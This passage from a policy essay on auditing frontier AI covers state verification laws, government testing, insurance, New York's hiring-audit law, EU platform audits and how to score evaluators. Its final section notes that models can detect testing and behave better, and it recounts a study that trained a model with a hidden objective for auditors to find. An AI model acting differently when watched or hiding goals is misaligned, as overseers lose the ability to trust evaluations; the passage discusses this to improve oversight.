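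Connecticut's law creates a pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A developer could use an IVO's certificate in its defence in court, but wouldn't be completely protected. Connecticut has gone further with the IVO model than any other state, according to AI Frontiers. The limit of five won't do much to prevent leniency, because a developer needs only one lenient IVO. But a judge or jury could decide that a certificate was worthless, which gives developers some reason to prefer an IVO with a good reputation. Virginia has told a state commission to study the same model.

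In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on standards for IVOs and another that creates a registry of AI auditors. He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies building the most powerful systems and what should count as an adequate audit. Registration helps a regulator keep track of auditors, but it doesn't show that they are competent or strict.

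Accounts of the California standards law's history conflict. AI Frontiers says that SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that Fathom backed, failed this session. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Newsom signed a verification standards law written by McNerney, but doesn't give its number. The signed law could be a later version of SB 813 or a separate bill. Which one it is matters because SB 813 would have given certificates a regulatory licence, by letting certified developers earn protection from some lawsuits.

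The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on outside audits of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as the one in Illinois. A single national rule would stop developers from looking for a lenient state, as device certifiers could once look for a lenient country. But it would also end the chance to compare different systems before choosing one, and nobody yet knows which works best.

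### Direct government review

A government could also do the testing itself. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and bar developers from releasing a system unless they took part in the testing. Developers then couldn't choose a more lenient tester or threaten to withhold a fee.

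An AI developer could still put pressure on politicians, who might then put pressure on the testers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is meant to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. But a president who wants an AI model released quickly, or who dislikes the company that made it, could threaten honest testing as much as a client could.

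Licensed private verifiers wouldn't escape this problem, because under the FRONTIER Act an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would decide who gets a licence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have already been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. An official could use the bill's independence test to exclude evaluators that are too close to a developer, or to exclude evaluators for political reasons. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help outsiders tell which had happened.

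### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers would rather require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster would want an honest assessment of the risk, and it could charge a careless developer more. LawAI argues that insurance can make people more careful when they have too little reason to reduce the risks they cause. For example, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street has fewer claims to pay when a fire doesn't spread.

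Whether this works for AI depends on how much of the loss the insurer would bear. For example, if a $1 million test cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would be worth $50 million to society. But if the policy paid out at most $1 billion, the test would save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it. Financial statement insurance has the same problem with a company as large as Enron, and the gap between the total loss and the insurer's share could be much wider for AI.

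Insurers also lack the information to set a sensible price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they can't see which AI models their customers use, how well the customers manage them or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still have no good way to verify customers' security. Compulsory insurance may therefore suit moderate and fairly frequent harms better than catastrophes. Someone would still have to examine the AI system, though that evaluator would at least work for an insurer with money at risk.

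### New York's hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen job applicants with certain automated tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Under this rule, Local Law 144, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't forbid employers from using a tool with a low ratio.

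Very few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used a covered tool. But the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a bad audit result could decide that it wasn't covered and publish nothing, so the published audits may be more favourable than audits overall.

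For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of the audits and found that the law didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors also had trouble getting data from the companies that sold the tools. A state audit in December 2025 found weak enforcement. The city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

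This is poor evidence on whether competing auditors become lenient, because there were few audits to study and nobody independently repeated them. Firms could apparently avoid an unfavourable audit most easily by not having one. That would be harder under the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers according to their spending, revenue and computing power, since these leave less room for argument. But the Act's verifiers would have to make judgements far more difficult than dividing one selection rate by another.

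The EU's Digital Services Act provides another example. It requires very large online platforms to be audited each year by an outside auditor that they choose and pay. The auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. In the first round, published in late 2024, auditors reported that several platforms had failed to meet some of their duties. Auditors paid by the companies they audit will therefore report some failures when the law lists specific duties and a regulator reads the report. It is still unknown how much more they would have found if the platforms had not been their clients.

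### Checking the verifiers

The Gujarat auditors measured things like smoke, which someone else could measure again. AI evaluators often can't agree on what to measure. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as they move from a single model to systems of several interacting ones. Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. Two honest evaluators may therefore reach the same wrong answer, and a back-check that repeats the same test won't reveal the error.

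A regulator could instead plant a fault and see which evaluators find it. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find the problem. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but not inspect its internal workings or training data, did not. The exercise was small, but it suggests that regulators could score evaluators without waiting for a disaster, and it supports evaluators' demands for better access.

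Such scores would also make assignment more practical. The government could let each developer keep the IVO it chose and assign a second one to check part of its work. IVOs that did well at finding planted faults could be given more of these checks. With so few developers, a levy to pay for this would be easy to collect. The bill's top tier includes only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A 0.5% levy on that spending would raise at least $17 million a year from each, or about $100 million from six.

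Assigning evaluators to developers wouldn't remove every reason to be lenient, since an evaluator's staff might hope for a job at the company they were checking. There may also be too few evaluators at first to give every developer a second one. Evaluators could become good at finding the kinds of fault that regulators plant and still miss a new kind, so regulators would have to keep changing the planted faults and compare evaluators' scores with the incidents that developers later report.
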